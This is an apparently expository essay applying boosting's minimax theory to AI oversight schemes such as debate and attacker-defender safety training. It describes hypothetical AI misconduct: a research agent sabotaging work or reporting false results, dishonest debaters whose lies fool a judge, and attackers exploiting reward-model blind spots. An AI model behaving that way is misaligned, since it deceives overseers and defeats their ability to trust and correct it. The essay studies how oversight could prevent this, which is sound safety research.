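# What boosting's minimax theory predicts about adversarial oversight games

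## Boosting as a game against an opponent who picks the hard cases

An oversight game is a way of supervising an AI system in which one player searches for cases that the supervision handles badly, while training pushes another player to handle them well. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and the verdict of a judge (a human or another model) supplies the training reward. In attacker-defender training, one model writes prompts meant to cause failures and a second model learns to answer them safely. In a simpler version with no second model, developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs and, during training, put extra weight on the cases that earlier overseers got wrong. The hope behind all of these is that an overseer of modest accuracy can become very accurate if it keeps meeting the cases where it is weakest.

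Boosting is a machine learning method that combines many prediction rules, each only slightly better than a coin flip, into a single rule that is almost always right. Its mathematical theory, which dates from the 1990s, treats training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, against an opponent who keeps moving weight onto the cases that the existing rules get wrong. The research behind the theory concerns classification problems such as spam filtering and letter recognition, a much simpler setting than debate or attacker-defender training. Any lesson for those is therefore an inference, and it holds only where the conditions of the theorems hold.

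### Weak and strong learning

In this field, a prediction rule is any procedure that takes a case and returns one of two labels. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of an email filter. A rule that marks a message as spam whenever it contains the phrase "buy now" will miss a lot of spam, because it offers no guidance on messages without the phrase, but it still predicts clearly better than guessing. Rough rules like this one are easy to find, but it is much harder to find a single rule that sorts nearly all mail correctly.

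In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether the ability to find rough rules always implies the ability to find accurate ones. They used a model of learning that Valiant had introduced in 1984, in which a learner sees labelled cases drawn at random from an unknown distribution and must return a rule. A strong learner can, with high probability and in reasonable computing time, bring the rule's error below any target, whatever the distribution. A weak learner must also succeed on every distribution, but it only has to bring the error down to 1/2 − γ, for some γ above zero. A coin flip has error 1/2, so γ, called the edge, measures how far the rule beats chance.

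The phrase "whatever the distribution" matters, as Kearns (1988) showed in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a project for a machine-learning class. He used the problem of telling quadratic residues (numbers that leave the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by *n*) from non-residues, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for anyone who does not know the factors of *n*. Kearns added two easy cases with fixed labels and chose the distribution so that each made up one percent of the cases with its label. A learner that memorises those two labels and flips a coin on the rest is right 50.5 percent of the time. If the cryptographic assumption is correct, no feasible learner can do noticeably better. The edge over chance comes entirely from the easy cases, so a learner that met only the other 99 percent would have none.

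Kearns also gave a counterexample to the obvious method of boosting, which is to run a weak learner many times on the same distribution and let the resulting rules vote. The learner in the counterexample looks for the features that positive cases share. One type of case makes up 51 percent of the positives, two other types make up 24 percent each, and a rare type makes up the remaining one percent. On a typical run, the learner sees the most common type first, produces a rule that fits only that type, and stops because the rule is right on 51 percent of the positives. At least 99 percent of runs end with a rule that rejects the rare type, so the majority vote rejects it too, however many rules are included.

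Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that weak and strong learning are equivalent, using a construction that changes the distribution between runs of the weak learner. The first run uses the original distribution. The second uses cases selected so that the first rule is right exactly half the time, no better than chance, so the weak learner has to find something new. The third uses only cases on which the first two rules disagree, and the final answer is the majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has error at most *a* on its own distribution, the majority has error at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³ on the original one. An error of 0.4 becomes 0.352, and an error of 0.1 becomes 0.028. Applying the construction recursively makes the error as small as desired.

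Schapire also stated the theorem's contrapositive. If no efficient learner can reach 99.9 percent accuracy on some class of problems, then there is a distribution of hard cases on which no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing.

### The mistake matrix and the minimax theorem

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) recast boosting as a game on a matrix. Each row is a rule from a finite set, and each column is a case from a finite list with known labels. An entry is 1 if the rule gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets the case right. The learner picks a row, and the opponent picks a column. The entry where they meet is the learner's loss, which the learner wants to be small and the opponent wants to be large.

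Both players may randomise by playing a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their moves. A mixed strategy over the columns is a weighting of the cases, and a rule's expected loss against it is the rule's weighted error. A mixed strategy over the rows is a weighted vote among the rules, and its expected loss on a case is the share of the vote that goes to the wrong label. M(P, Q) denotes the expected loss when the learner plays P over the rules and the opponent plays Q over the cases.

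Randomising matters because of the question of who moves first. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has to announce a single hand loses every time to an opponent who can reply to it. A player who announces "each hand with probability one third" gives nothing away and suffers half a loss on average (counting a tie as half) against any reply. John von Neumann proved that mixing removes the disadvantage of moving first in every finite zero-sum game. His minimax theorem is the equation

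max over Q of [min over P of M(P, Q)] = min over P of [max over Q of M(P, Q)]

On the left-hand side, the opponent commits first and the learner replies; on the right, the order is reversed. Both sides equal the value of the game.

The main result of boosting theory follows from the theorem. Suppose the rules have an edge γ, meaning that for every weighting of the cases some rule has weighted error at most 1/2 − γ. Then the left-hand side is at most 1/2 − γ, because the learner can always reply to the opponent's weighting with that rule. By the theorem, the right-hand side is also at most 1/2 − γ, so the learner has a mixture of rules that it could announce in advance and that loses at most 1/2 − γ against every weighting. This includes any weighting that puts everything on one case, so on each case less than half of the vote goes to the wrong label. The weighted majority is therefore right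 on every case in the list, even though the assumption guaranteed only a mediocre rule for each weighting, possibly a different one each time.

The implication also runs backwards. Suppose some weighted vote gives the wrong label at most 1/2 − γ of the total on every case. Its loss against any weighting of the cases is then at most 1/2 − γ as well. That loss is an average over the rules in the vote, and at least one rule must do as well as the average, so at least one rule has the required edge on that weighting. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010), in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability*, state the two directions as a single theorem: a set of cases is weakly learnable with a given edge if and only if a weighted vote separates the two labels with a margin of the same size. (They measure the edge as accuracy minus error, which makes their number twice γ, and they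 count a rule that is reliably wrong as useful, since a vote can give it a negative weight.)

Because of this equivalence, anyone who assumes that, for every weighting of the cases, some available rule does slightly better than chance has also assumed that some vote among those rules gets every case right. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer call the assumption unrealistic for that reason, since it fails if two identical cases have opposite labels.

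### An example with three rules

The table below is a mistake matrix with three rules and four cases. A 1 marks an error.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we set case 4 aside for now, the opponent can put weight only on cases 1 to 3. At least one of these cases must have a weight of 1/3 or less, and the rule that is wrong on that case has a weighted error of at most 1/3. The opponent's best choice is to weight the cases equally, which gives every rule an error of exactly 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 1/3, and the edge is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The learner's best mixture gives each rule a third of the vote. Each rule is wrong on one of the three cases, but the other two rules are right on that case, so the majority makes no mistakes.

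If we add a case 4 that all three rules get wrong, the opponent puts all of the weight on it. Every rule and every vote among the rules then has error 1, so the value of the game rises from 1/3 to 1. The majority vote is still right on cases 1 to 3, but the theorem doesn't cover this kind of partial success.

The opponent can destroy the edge without going that far. Equal weights of 1/4 on the four cases already leave each rule wrong on half of the total weight, which is no better than a coin flip. Letting rules vote in reverse does not help the learner either. If A, B and C have vote weights *a*, *b* and *c*, positive or negative, the votes for the right label minus the votes for the wrong one come to *b* + *c* − *a* on case 1, *a* + *c* − *b* on case 2, *a* + *b* − *c* on case 3 and −(*a* + *b* + *c*) on case 4. These four numbers add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. No choice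 of vote weights therefore gets all four cases right, and the learner needs a different rule.

### Multiplicative weights and regret

The minimax theorem shows that a good vote exists, but not how to find it. Linear programming can compute the best mixture for a small matrix whose entries are all known. But in boosting, the set of possible rules may be enormous, and a rule is known only once the weak learner returns it. Freund and Schapire therefore used repeated play, in which a player adjusts to the losses of earlier rounds.

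A paper from the year before, Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduces the idea with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to divide a fixed stake among friends according to how well they are doing. The method for dividing the stake is a multiplicative update of weights. For a player with *n* possible moves, it works like this:

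1. Give each move a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each move with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Observe the loss, between 0 and 1, that each move would have suffered in that round.
4. Multiply the weight of each move by β raised to the power of its loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A move with loss 0 keeps its weight, and a move with loss 1 has its weight cut by the full factor β.
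5. Go back to step 2.

Regret, the measure of success, is the player's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains why regret is used in his 2026 foreword to Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning*, first published in 2019. When an arbitrary or even hostile source produces the data, there is no underlying distribution and so no "expected error" to measure, but one can still compare the player with a fixed strategy. This comparison assumes nothing about the opponent, who may even know the player's mixture before choosing a reply.

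If a game lasts T rounds and the player sets β to 1/(1 + √(2 ln *n* / T)), where ln is the natural logarithm, then the player's average loss per round exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most

Δ = √(2 ln *n* / T) + (ln *n*) / T

Freund and Schapire prove the bound behind this by tracking the total weight. Each round multiplies the total by at most 1 − (1 − β) × (the player's loss in that round), because the player loses most when heavily weighted moves do badly, and the update cuts the weights of those moves. Large losses therefore leave a small total, but the total can never fall below the weight of the best single move, which is β raised to the power of that move's cumulative loss. Combining these two bounds and taking logarithms bounds the player's cumulative loss in terms of the best move's. The average excess Δ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and it depends on the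 number of moves only through that number's logarithm.

Low regret also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the left-hand side of the equation (where the learner moves second) cannot exceed the right-hand side. To show that the right-hand side is also no larger than the left, we let the learner play multiplicative weights for T rounds and let the opponent answer each mixture with a best response, the reply that maximizes the learner's loss. We call the learner's average loss per round L, and average each player's mixtures over the T rounds.

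Suppose first that the learner commits to its averaged mixture. Its loss is then at most L against any reply, because the opponent has already been choosing the worst reply to each mixture separately, and a single reply to the average can't produce a higher loss. The right-hand side is therefore at most L. Now suppose the opponent commits to its averaged mixture. By the regret bound, L is at most Δ more than the loss of the best fixed strategy against that mixture. That loss is at most the left-hand side, where the opponent can choose any mixture. The right-hand side therefore exceeds the left by at most Δ, and since Δ can be made arbitrarily small, the two sides are equal.

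Besides proving the theorem, the argument shows that the two averaged mixtures are within Δ of optimal. The moves in the final rounds may not be. Orabona gives the example of a game in which one player picks *x* to minimise (*x* − 5)(*y* − 5) and the other picks *y* to maximise it. When both players follow a standard low-regret method, the running averages of their moves converge to the solution at (5, 5), but the moves themselves never settle there.

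Mixing is also essential to the theorem. In another of Orabona's examples, the loss is (*x* − *y*)², with both numbers between −1 and 1. If the minimising player commits first, the best choice is 0 and the loss is 1. If the maximising player commits first, the minimising player copies the number and the loss is 0. Once the maximising player may toss a coin between −1 and 1, both orders of play give a value of 1.

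### The booster plays the opponent

In this game, the boosting algorithm plays the opponent rather than the learner. On every round it gives the weak learner a weighting of the cases, and choosing weightings is the opponent's move. Freund and Schapire therefore run multiplicative weights on a flipped version of the matrix, with a row for each case, a column for each rule, and a 1 wherever the rule is right. The booster's loss is the accuracy of the rule the weak learner returns, so minimizing that loss means finding weightings on which the weak learner does badly.

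The booster starts with equal weights on all the cases. In each round, the weak learner returns a rule with weighted accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ. The booster then multiplies the weight of every case the rule got right by β and leaves the other weights alone, so that after rescaling, the cases the rule got wrong count for more. After T rounds, the booster takes an unweighted vote of the T rules.

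The bound on the booster's regret explains why the vote is right on every case. The weak learner's accuracy was at least 1/2 + γ in every round, so the booster's average loss is also at least 1/2 + γ. By the regret bound, this average is at most Δ more than the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. That choice is to put all the weight in every round on the case that the fewest rules got right, and its average loss is the share of rules that are right on that case. This share is therefore at least 1/2 + γ − Δ. When Δ is below γ, the share is above one half, so the majority is right on that case and on all the others.

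The opponent in boosting is part of the training procedure and can only reweight a fixed list of training examples, so it has much less freedom than an attacker model or a dishonest debater.

The formula for Δ determines how many rounds the procedure needs. With 1,000 cases and an edge of 0.1, Δ falls below γ after about 1,520 rounds. The corresponding β is roughly 0.91, so a case loses about nine percent of its weight, before rescaling, each time a rule gets it right. With an edge of 0.01, the number of rounds rises to about 139,500 and β to about 0.99. A tenfold smaller edge requires nearly a hundred times as many rounds because the number of rounds grows roughly with 1/γ². The number of cases matters far less, since going from a thousand to a million at the same edge only doubles the number of rounds.

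The best-known boosting algorithm is AdaBoost, which comes from the 1995 paper. It fixes two practical defects of the procedure above, which requires knowing γ beforehand to set β and counts a good rule no more than a poor one. AdaBoost measures the weighted error ε of each rule as it arrives. It sets β to ε/(1 − ε) for that round, multiplies the weights of the correctly handled cases by this β, and gives the rule a vote of ln(1/β). A more accurate rule therefore changes the weights more and counts for more in the final answer. Freund and Schapire point out that, for rules that return yes or no, the update leaves the latest rule with an error of exactly 1/2 on the new weights, so the weak learner gains nothing by returning the same rule again.

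On the first three cases of the earlier example, AdaBoost runs as follows.

| Round | Weights on cases 1, 2, 3 | Rule returned | Weighted error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A | 1/3 | ln 2 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | B | 1/4 | ln 3 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | C | 1/6 | ln 5 |

After the third round, the weighted vote is right on all three cases. It is closest on case 3, where rule C is wrong with a vote of ln 5 and the other two rules outvote it with ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6. If the list includes case 4, the algorithm makes no progress. With initial weights of 1/4 each, every rule has an error of 1/2. This makes β equal to 1, so the chosen rule's vote is ln 1 = 0 and the weights don't change.

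For AdaBoost, Freund and Schapire prove that if every rule has error at most 1/2 − γ, the final vote is wrong on at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the cases after T rounds. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the vote makes no mistakes once this bound falls below 1/1,000. That takes about 346 rounds at an edge γ of 0.1, compared with 1,520 for the simpler procedure, and about 34,500 at an edge of 0.01. When the edge varies from round to round, the bound depends on the sum of the squared edges, so a few rounds with a large edge can make up for many with a small one.

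In practice the edge varies and usually shrinks. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, observe that the weighted error of the rules tends to rise as boosting proceeds, possibly to 1/2, because each round shifts more weight to the cases that earlier rules got wrong. The bound remains useful if the error rises slowly enough, but they left characterising when this happens as an open problem.

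### Accuracy on new cases

The results so far concern a fixed list of cases with known labels. A user of a spam filter cares about tomorrow's mail, and a vote that is perfect on the list may still do badly on new mail. The first analysis of this gap, which Schapire explains in the 2002 overview, bounds the error on new cases by the error on the list plus a term that grows with √(*Td*/*m*), where *T* is the number of rounds, *d* measures the complexity of the individual rules, and *m* is the number of cases on the list. On this account, running boosting for many rounds should eventually increase the error on new cases, because the combined rule becomes complex enough to fit accidents of the list.

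Experiments often showed the opposite. Schapire and colleagues boosted decision trees on a dataset of printed letters. A single tree was wrong on 13.8 percent of new cases. After five rounds, the combined vote made no mistakes on the training cases and was wrong on 8.4 percent of new ones. Later rounds had no training errors left to remove, but by round 1,000, when the combined trees had more than two million nodes, the error on new cases had fallen to 3.1 percent.

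The same researchers proposed an explanation based on margins. The margin of a case is the share of the vote for the right label minus the largest share for any wrong one. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the vote is right. In the game with two labels, an edge of γ guarantees that some vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every case, since the right label gets at least 1/2 + γ of the vote and the wrong label at most 1/2 − γ. (In the three-rule example, every margin is 1/3, twice the edge of 1/6.) AdaBoost does not always find the vote with the largest possible margins, but it concentrates weight on the cases with the smallest margins, even when no errors are left. In the letter experiment, 7.7 percent of the training cases had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100 rounds.

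Large margins help because a simpler vote can then approximate the full one. If the right label wins comfortably on nearly every case, a small random sample of the voting rules would give almost the same answers, and a vote among so few rules has little capacity to fit chance patterns in the training data. Schapire and colleagues used this idea to derive a bound on test error with two parts: the share of training cases whose margin is at most some threshold θ, and a term of order √(*d*/(*m*θ²)), up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. A small edge weakens the bound because it guarantees only small margins, which force a small θ and so require many more training cases.

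The bound is a poor quantitative tool. Its authors acknowledged that it only becomes meaningful with training sets in the tens of thousands, and that AdaBoost does much better than it predicts. Larger margins also don't reliably improve performance. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, also formulated prediction as a game between a player who selects cases and a player who combines rules, and described an algorithm that converges to the optimal strategy. After comparing it with AdaBoost, Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete". In one of Breiman's experiments, on a dataset of 351 cases, every margin increased, but so did the error on new cases. On this evidence, playing the game better on the listed cases does not guarantee better results elsewhere. Schapire reports that Vladimir Koltchinskii and others later proved margin bounds tight enough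 to give useful numerical predictions.

All of these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. The minimax result covers any reweighting of the training list, and the margin bounds cover fresh draws from that source. Neither covers a case that someone composes after training in order to defeat the finished vote.

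## The view that equilibrium play gives safe behaviour

Boosting's guarantees do not cover the kind of case that an attacker model or a dishonest debater composes. On the optimistic view of oversight games, developers should therefore include this opponent in training. The view holds that if both players keep improving until the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, the opponent has no winning case left. Developers would then only need to write rules under which honest or safe behaviour is the best strategy and train for long enough, without having to foresee how the system might fail.

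Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set the view out as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of a debate game.
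2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting tolerates errors at that rate.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. One reason is that nobody knows how to show that a model in training is not holding back strategies that would earn it more reward. The theorems behind the optimistic view mostly concern the claim about error rates. They describe what an equilibrium would guarantee, whether or not training reaches one.

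### How boosting maps onto oversight

| | Boosting | Debate | Attacker-defender training | Label weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A case | A labelled example from a fixed list | A question plus the arguments about it | A prompt | A prompt or output that needs a human judgement |
| Who sets the weights | The boosting algorithm | The dishonest debater, by choosing the arguments | The attacker, by choosing the prompts | The training procedure |
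| The weak learner | A procedure that returns a rule for any weighting | The judge, with an honest debater's help | The training step that updates the defender | The human or model labellers |
| What developers deploy | A vote of all the rules | The debater's answer, without a debate | The latest defender | One model trained on all the labels |
| The edge | Weighted accuracy minus 1/2 | The judge's chance of siding with the honest debater, minus 1/2 | The defender's score on the attacker's prompts, minus a baseline | The labellers' accuracy on the weighted cases, minus a baseline |

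The match is closest for label weighting, where the cases form a fixed list and the training procedure itself moves the weight. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) draws this link explicitly. In its procedure, a language model answers every prompt on a list several times, and an automatic check keeps the correct answers. The prompts that the model never answered correctly go to a weak labeller, which must answer at least a fraction β of any set of prompts correctly. The next model trains on both kinds of answer, and the cycle repeats. Unlike in boosting, the learner can fit its training data perfectly, and only the labels are poor. The edge β is also measured from zero rather than one half, because a guess at an open-ended question is nearly always wrong.

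Amin and colleagues tested the procedure on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. After five rounds on grade-school maths problems, the model solved 44.6 percent of new problems when the labeller concentrated on failed prompts, and 42.0 percent when the labeller received the same number of random prompts. On Python coding problems, concentrating on failures raised accuracy on the training problems from 59.9 to 69.0 percent but made little difference on new ones (32.8 percent against 33.4). Concentrating on failures therefore helped modestly, and more reliably on training problems than on new ones.

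The mapping from boosting to debate is partly an inference. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines debate as a zero-sum game with a finite set of strategies for each player, so von Neumann's theorem applies. One player answers a question drawn from a fixed distribution, and the other disputes the answer. A protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the first player to answer almost all questions correctly. The dishonest debater can choose the arguments but not the questions, so success means accuracy over the distribution of questions, whereas boosting's guarantee covers every case on the list. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) connects debate to regret minimisation, the method behind boosting's proofs, but it uses a best-response oracle (a subroutine that returns the best move against given opposing play)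 rather than weak learners.

The edge carries over well to debate, because the natural baseline for a judge who picks one of two sides is a coin flip. With more than two possible answers, the baseline becomes a problem, as Schapire (1999) explained in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting*. The simplest extension of AdaBoost to several labels fails when the weak learner cannot reach 50 percent accuracy, which may be far above chance, on the hard weightings. Other versions solve this by reducing the task to a series of two-way questions about whether the label of a case is *y* or *y*′. Two debaters who defend different answers put the same sort of question to the judge.

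In attacker-defender training, the attacker's distribution over prompts is a mixed strategy in exactly the same sense as in the boosting game. The analogy with boosting is looser at deployment. A rule drawn at random from a boosted mixture can be wrong on a given case almost half the time, and only the majority vote removes the errors. Developers can take a majority vote over yes-or-no verdicts but not over free-text replies. Even a good mixture of defenders would therefore give a weaker guarantee than a boosted classifier, unless someone finds a substitute for the vote.

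### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. In its simplest form, the game runs as follows:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

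Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The agents learn by self-play, as Go and chess programs do. After training, a user needs only the stated answer, not the debate.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind, without ever covering beaches, prices or other destinations. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, but strong players will follow the branch that matters most. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go can judge who is stronger without being able to evaluate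 the moves.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. They hope that, if it holds, both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, ordinary training methods can find an approximate equilibrium, and the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

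Their formal result replaces the human with a polynomial-time judge, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With no debate, this judge can settle only the questions it can work out alone. If Alice may make one statement, she can present a solution for the judge to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can find out whether Alice has a claim that survives every possible reply. Further rounds let the judge settle questions with more layers of claim and reply. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

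Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 100 such steps a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to subtract and test one number for primality, yet a capable Bob always wins if Alice's total is wrong and has no winning reply if it is right.

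The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. If the computation has *s* elementary logic operations, the judge reads about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million operations. The paper proves that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

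Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who will find any flaw that exists. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, because a debater with limited power may know that an argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it.

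The results also differ from boosting, which amplifies a slight advantage over chance. The judge in the PSPACE theorem is never wrong about the last statement, and debate extends this reliability from small questions to enormous ones. If the judge in the counting debate got the last step wrong 45 percent of the time, a false total would survive in 45 percent of debates, and further argument would not lower that rate.

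The minimax theorem does, however, give debate a result much like boosting's, with the training reward in place of the vote. This result is inferred from the theory and does not appear in the 2018 paper. Suppose that, on some question, for every mixture of dishonest strategies there is an honest strategy that wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of honest strategies then wins with at least that probability against every dishonest strategy. If the two debaters have the same options and two honest debaters split their wins evenly, the value of the game is 1/2. A debater whose opponent sometimes lied could win more than half the time by switching to the honest mixture, so no equilibrium contains a lie. Even if the judge's individual verdicts are wrong 45 percent of the time, a debater that maximises its chance of winning will always tell the truth.

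The edge has to exist on each question separately, because a debater sees the question before deciding whether to lie. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, it existed on most questions but not all. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, which it did with 59.4 percent accuracy. Two agents that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest agent won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2 percent and the honest agent won on 85.2 percent. When the liar no longer had to name a digit in advance, the honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

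The judge's errors on random pixels were spread over many digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that agents may reveal only bright pixels, which prevents an honest agent from refuting a false 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. In boosting terms, the opponent moved its weight to the images where the honest agent had no good reply, and lying is the best strategy on those images.

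### An equilibrium theorem for attackers and defenders

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove the most direct statement of the optimistic view, which is that at equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. In their game, an attacker sends a prompt, a defender replies, and a reward model (a model trained to score replies) gives the reply a score between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximise the score and the attacker tries to minimise it. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe reply scores zero or more. A plain refusal scores zero because it is safe but unhelpful.

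The proof is by contradiction. Let V be the expected score at equilibrium.

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score zero against any attacker. At equilibrium no switch raises the defender's score, so V is at least zero.
2. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe reply. The attacker could switch to sending that prompt every time, and the score would be −1. At equilibrium no switch lowers the score below V, so V is at most −1.
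3. V cannot be at least zero and at most −1, so no such prompt exists.

The theorem covers prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium because the attacker could switch to any single prompt, just as the boosting opponent can put all the weight on one case.

The argument also works when the players are only close to equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than δ by switching strategies, the first step gives V ≥ −δ, and the second shows that the reply to any prompt scores at least V − δ ≥ −2δ. An unsafe reply scores −1, so every reply is safe as long as δ is below 1/2.

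However, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies at random. For a defender that samples, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. If the reward model gives excellent safe replies a score of 1 and unsafe replies a score of −1, a defender could reply unsafely to a prompt half the time and still average zero by giving excellent safe replies the other half. The proof would also rule out unsafe replies from a defender that samples if no safe reply could score above zero, but then the reward would not measure helpfulness.

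### What the proof requires

The second step of the proof fails for any prompt the attacker cannot send, because it relies on the attacker being able to switch to that prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the attackers their game allows. In their training, the attacker rewrites seed prompts from an existing collection and earns a bonus for preserving the harmful or harmless intent of the original. Each attack consists of one prompt and one reply. The guarantee therefore does not cover a real adversary who writes a prompt from scratch or spreads a request over a long conversation.

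"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model scores a harmful reply as safe, the attacker gains nothing by eliciting it, so an equilibrium can contain that reply. If it scores a harmless reply as harmful, the attacker has an incentive to send the prompt repeatedly. Play therefore concentrates on false alarms rather than on harms that the reward model misses.

In practice, Liu and colleagues use different rewards from those in the theorem. A defender that refuses everything would be useless, so the attacker also sends harmless prompts that look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them. One part of the reward depends on whether the reply is harmful, and another on whether the defender was right to refuse or to answer. If each part is worth one point, the defender's scores are as follows.

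| | Harmless refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign prompt | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Refusing everything still scores at least zero, so the first step of the proof holds, and the second step rules out harmful answers to harmful prompts. But a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores zero, so the proof no longer excludes it. If the penalty for wrongful refusals is larger than the penalty for harmful answers, refusing a benign prompt scores below zero, and the first step fails too.

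Two further reward terms, for following a format and for keeping the intent of the seed prompt, do not fit a zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as constraints on the strategies each player may use, and replace the constraints with penalties during training. They argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of the constraints is that the defender must not refuse benign queries, which rules out the always-refusing defender that the first step relies on.

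The proof can be repaired by assuming that, for every mixture of prompts the attacker may play, some permitted defender scores at least zero on average. This has the same form as the weak learning assumption in boosting. In the original theorem, the assumption held automatically because any model can refuse. Once the defender also has to be useful, some permitted defender must be able, for each mixture, to tell disguised harmful prompts from suspicious-looking benign ones well enough to average at least zero. The theorem gives no reason to believe this, and whether it is true probably depends on the model and the attacks.

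Liu and colleagues also say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. In tests, their trained models gave harmful replies less often but still gave some.

### What boosting theory predicts

The equilibrium theorem contains no edge and no number of rounds, so it doesn't describe how training should progress as it approaches equilibrium. Boosting theory does describe this, and if the mapping is sound, it yields four predictions about oversight games.

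Training stops making progress where the judge has no edge over chance. If a judge sides with the honest debater only half the time on some kind of argument, truth and falsehood earn the same reward there, and more of the same training will not separate them. Amin and colleagues expect something similar when people label data. Once human labellers have solved the easiest coding problems on a list, equally qualified labellers should solve a far smaller share of the rest. The paper gives two ways to slow this decline. Labellers can correct an improved model's nearly right answers instead of starting from nothing, and a fixed budget allows more attempts per problem as the list of unsolved problems shrinks. In experiments with a language model as the labeller, the extra attempts were enough to keep accuracy up.

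A second prediction is that halving the edge should make training about four times as long, because boosting's rounds grow as one over the square of the edge. In the procedure of Amin and colleagues, rounds grow only as one over the edge, because an automatic check can recognise correct answers and keep them. The edge here is β, the minimum fraction of the remaining prompts that each round solves. By their bound, bringing the error down to one percent takes about 74 rounds when β is 0.1 and about 731 when β is 0.01. Oversight should therefore scale much better where someone can verify answers than where the only signal is a verdict slightly better than chance.

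The number of possible cases also matters, but only through its logarithm. Liu and colleagues limited prompts to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logarithm of the number of possible prompts is about 23,600, and the simple boosting procedure would need about 5.2 million rounds at an edge of 0.1. Liu and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps. The comparison is rough, since the boosting figure is a worst-case bound and most strings of tokens are gibberish. But it shows that a practical attacker has to generalise from the prompts it tries, because it can't work through every possible prompt as a booster works through its list.

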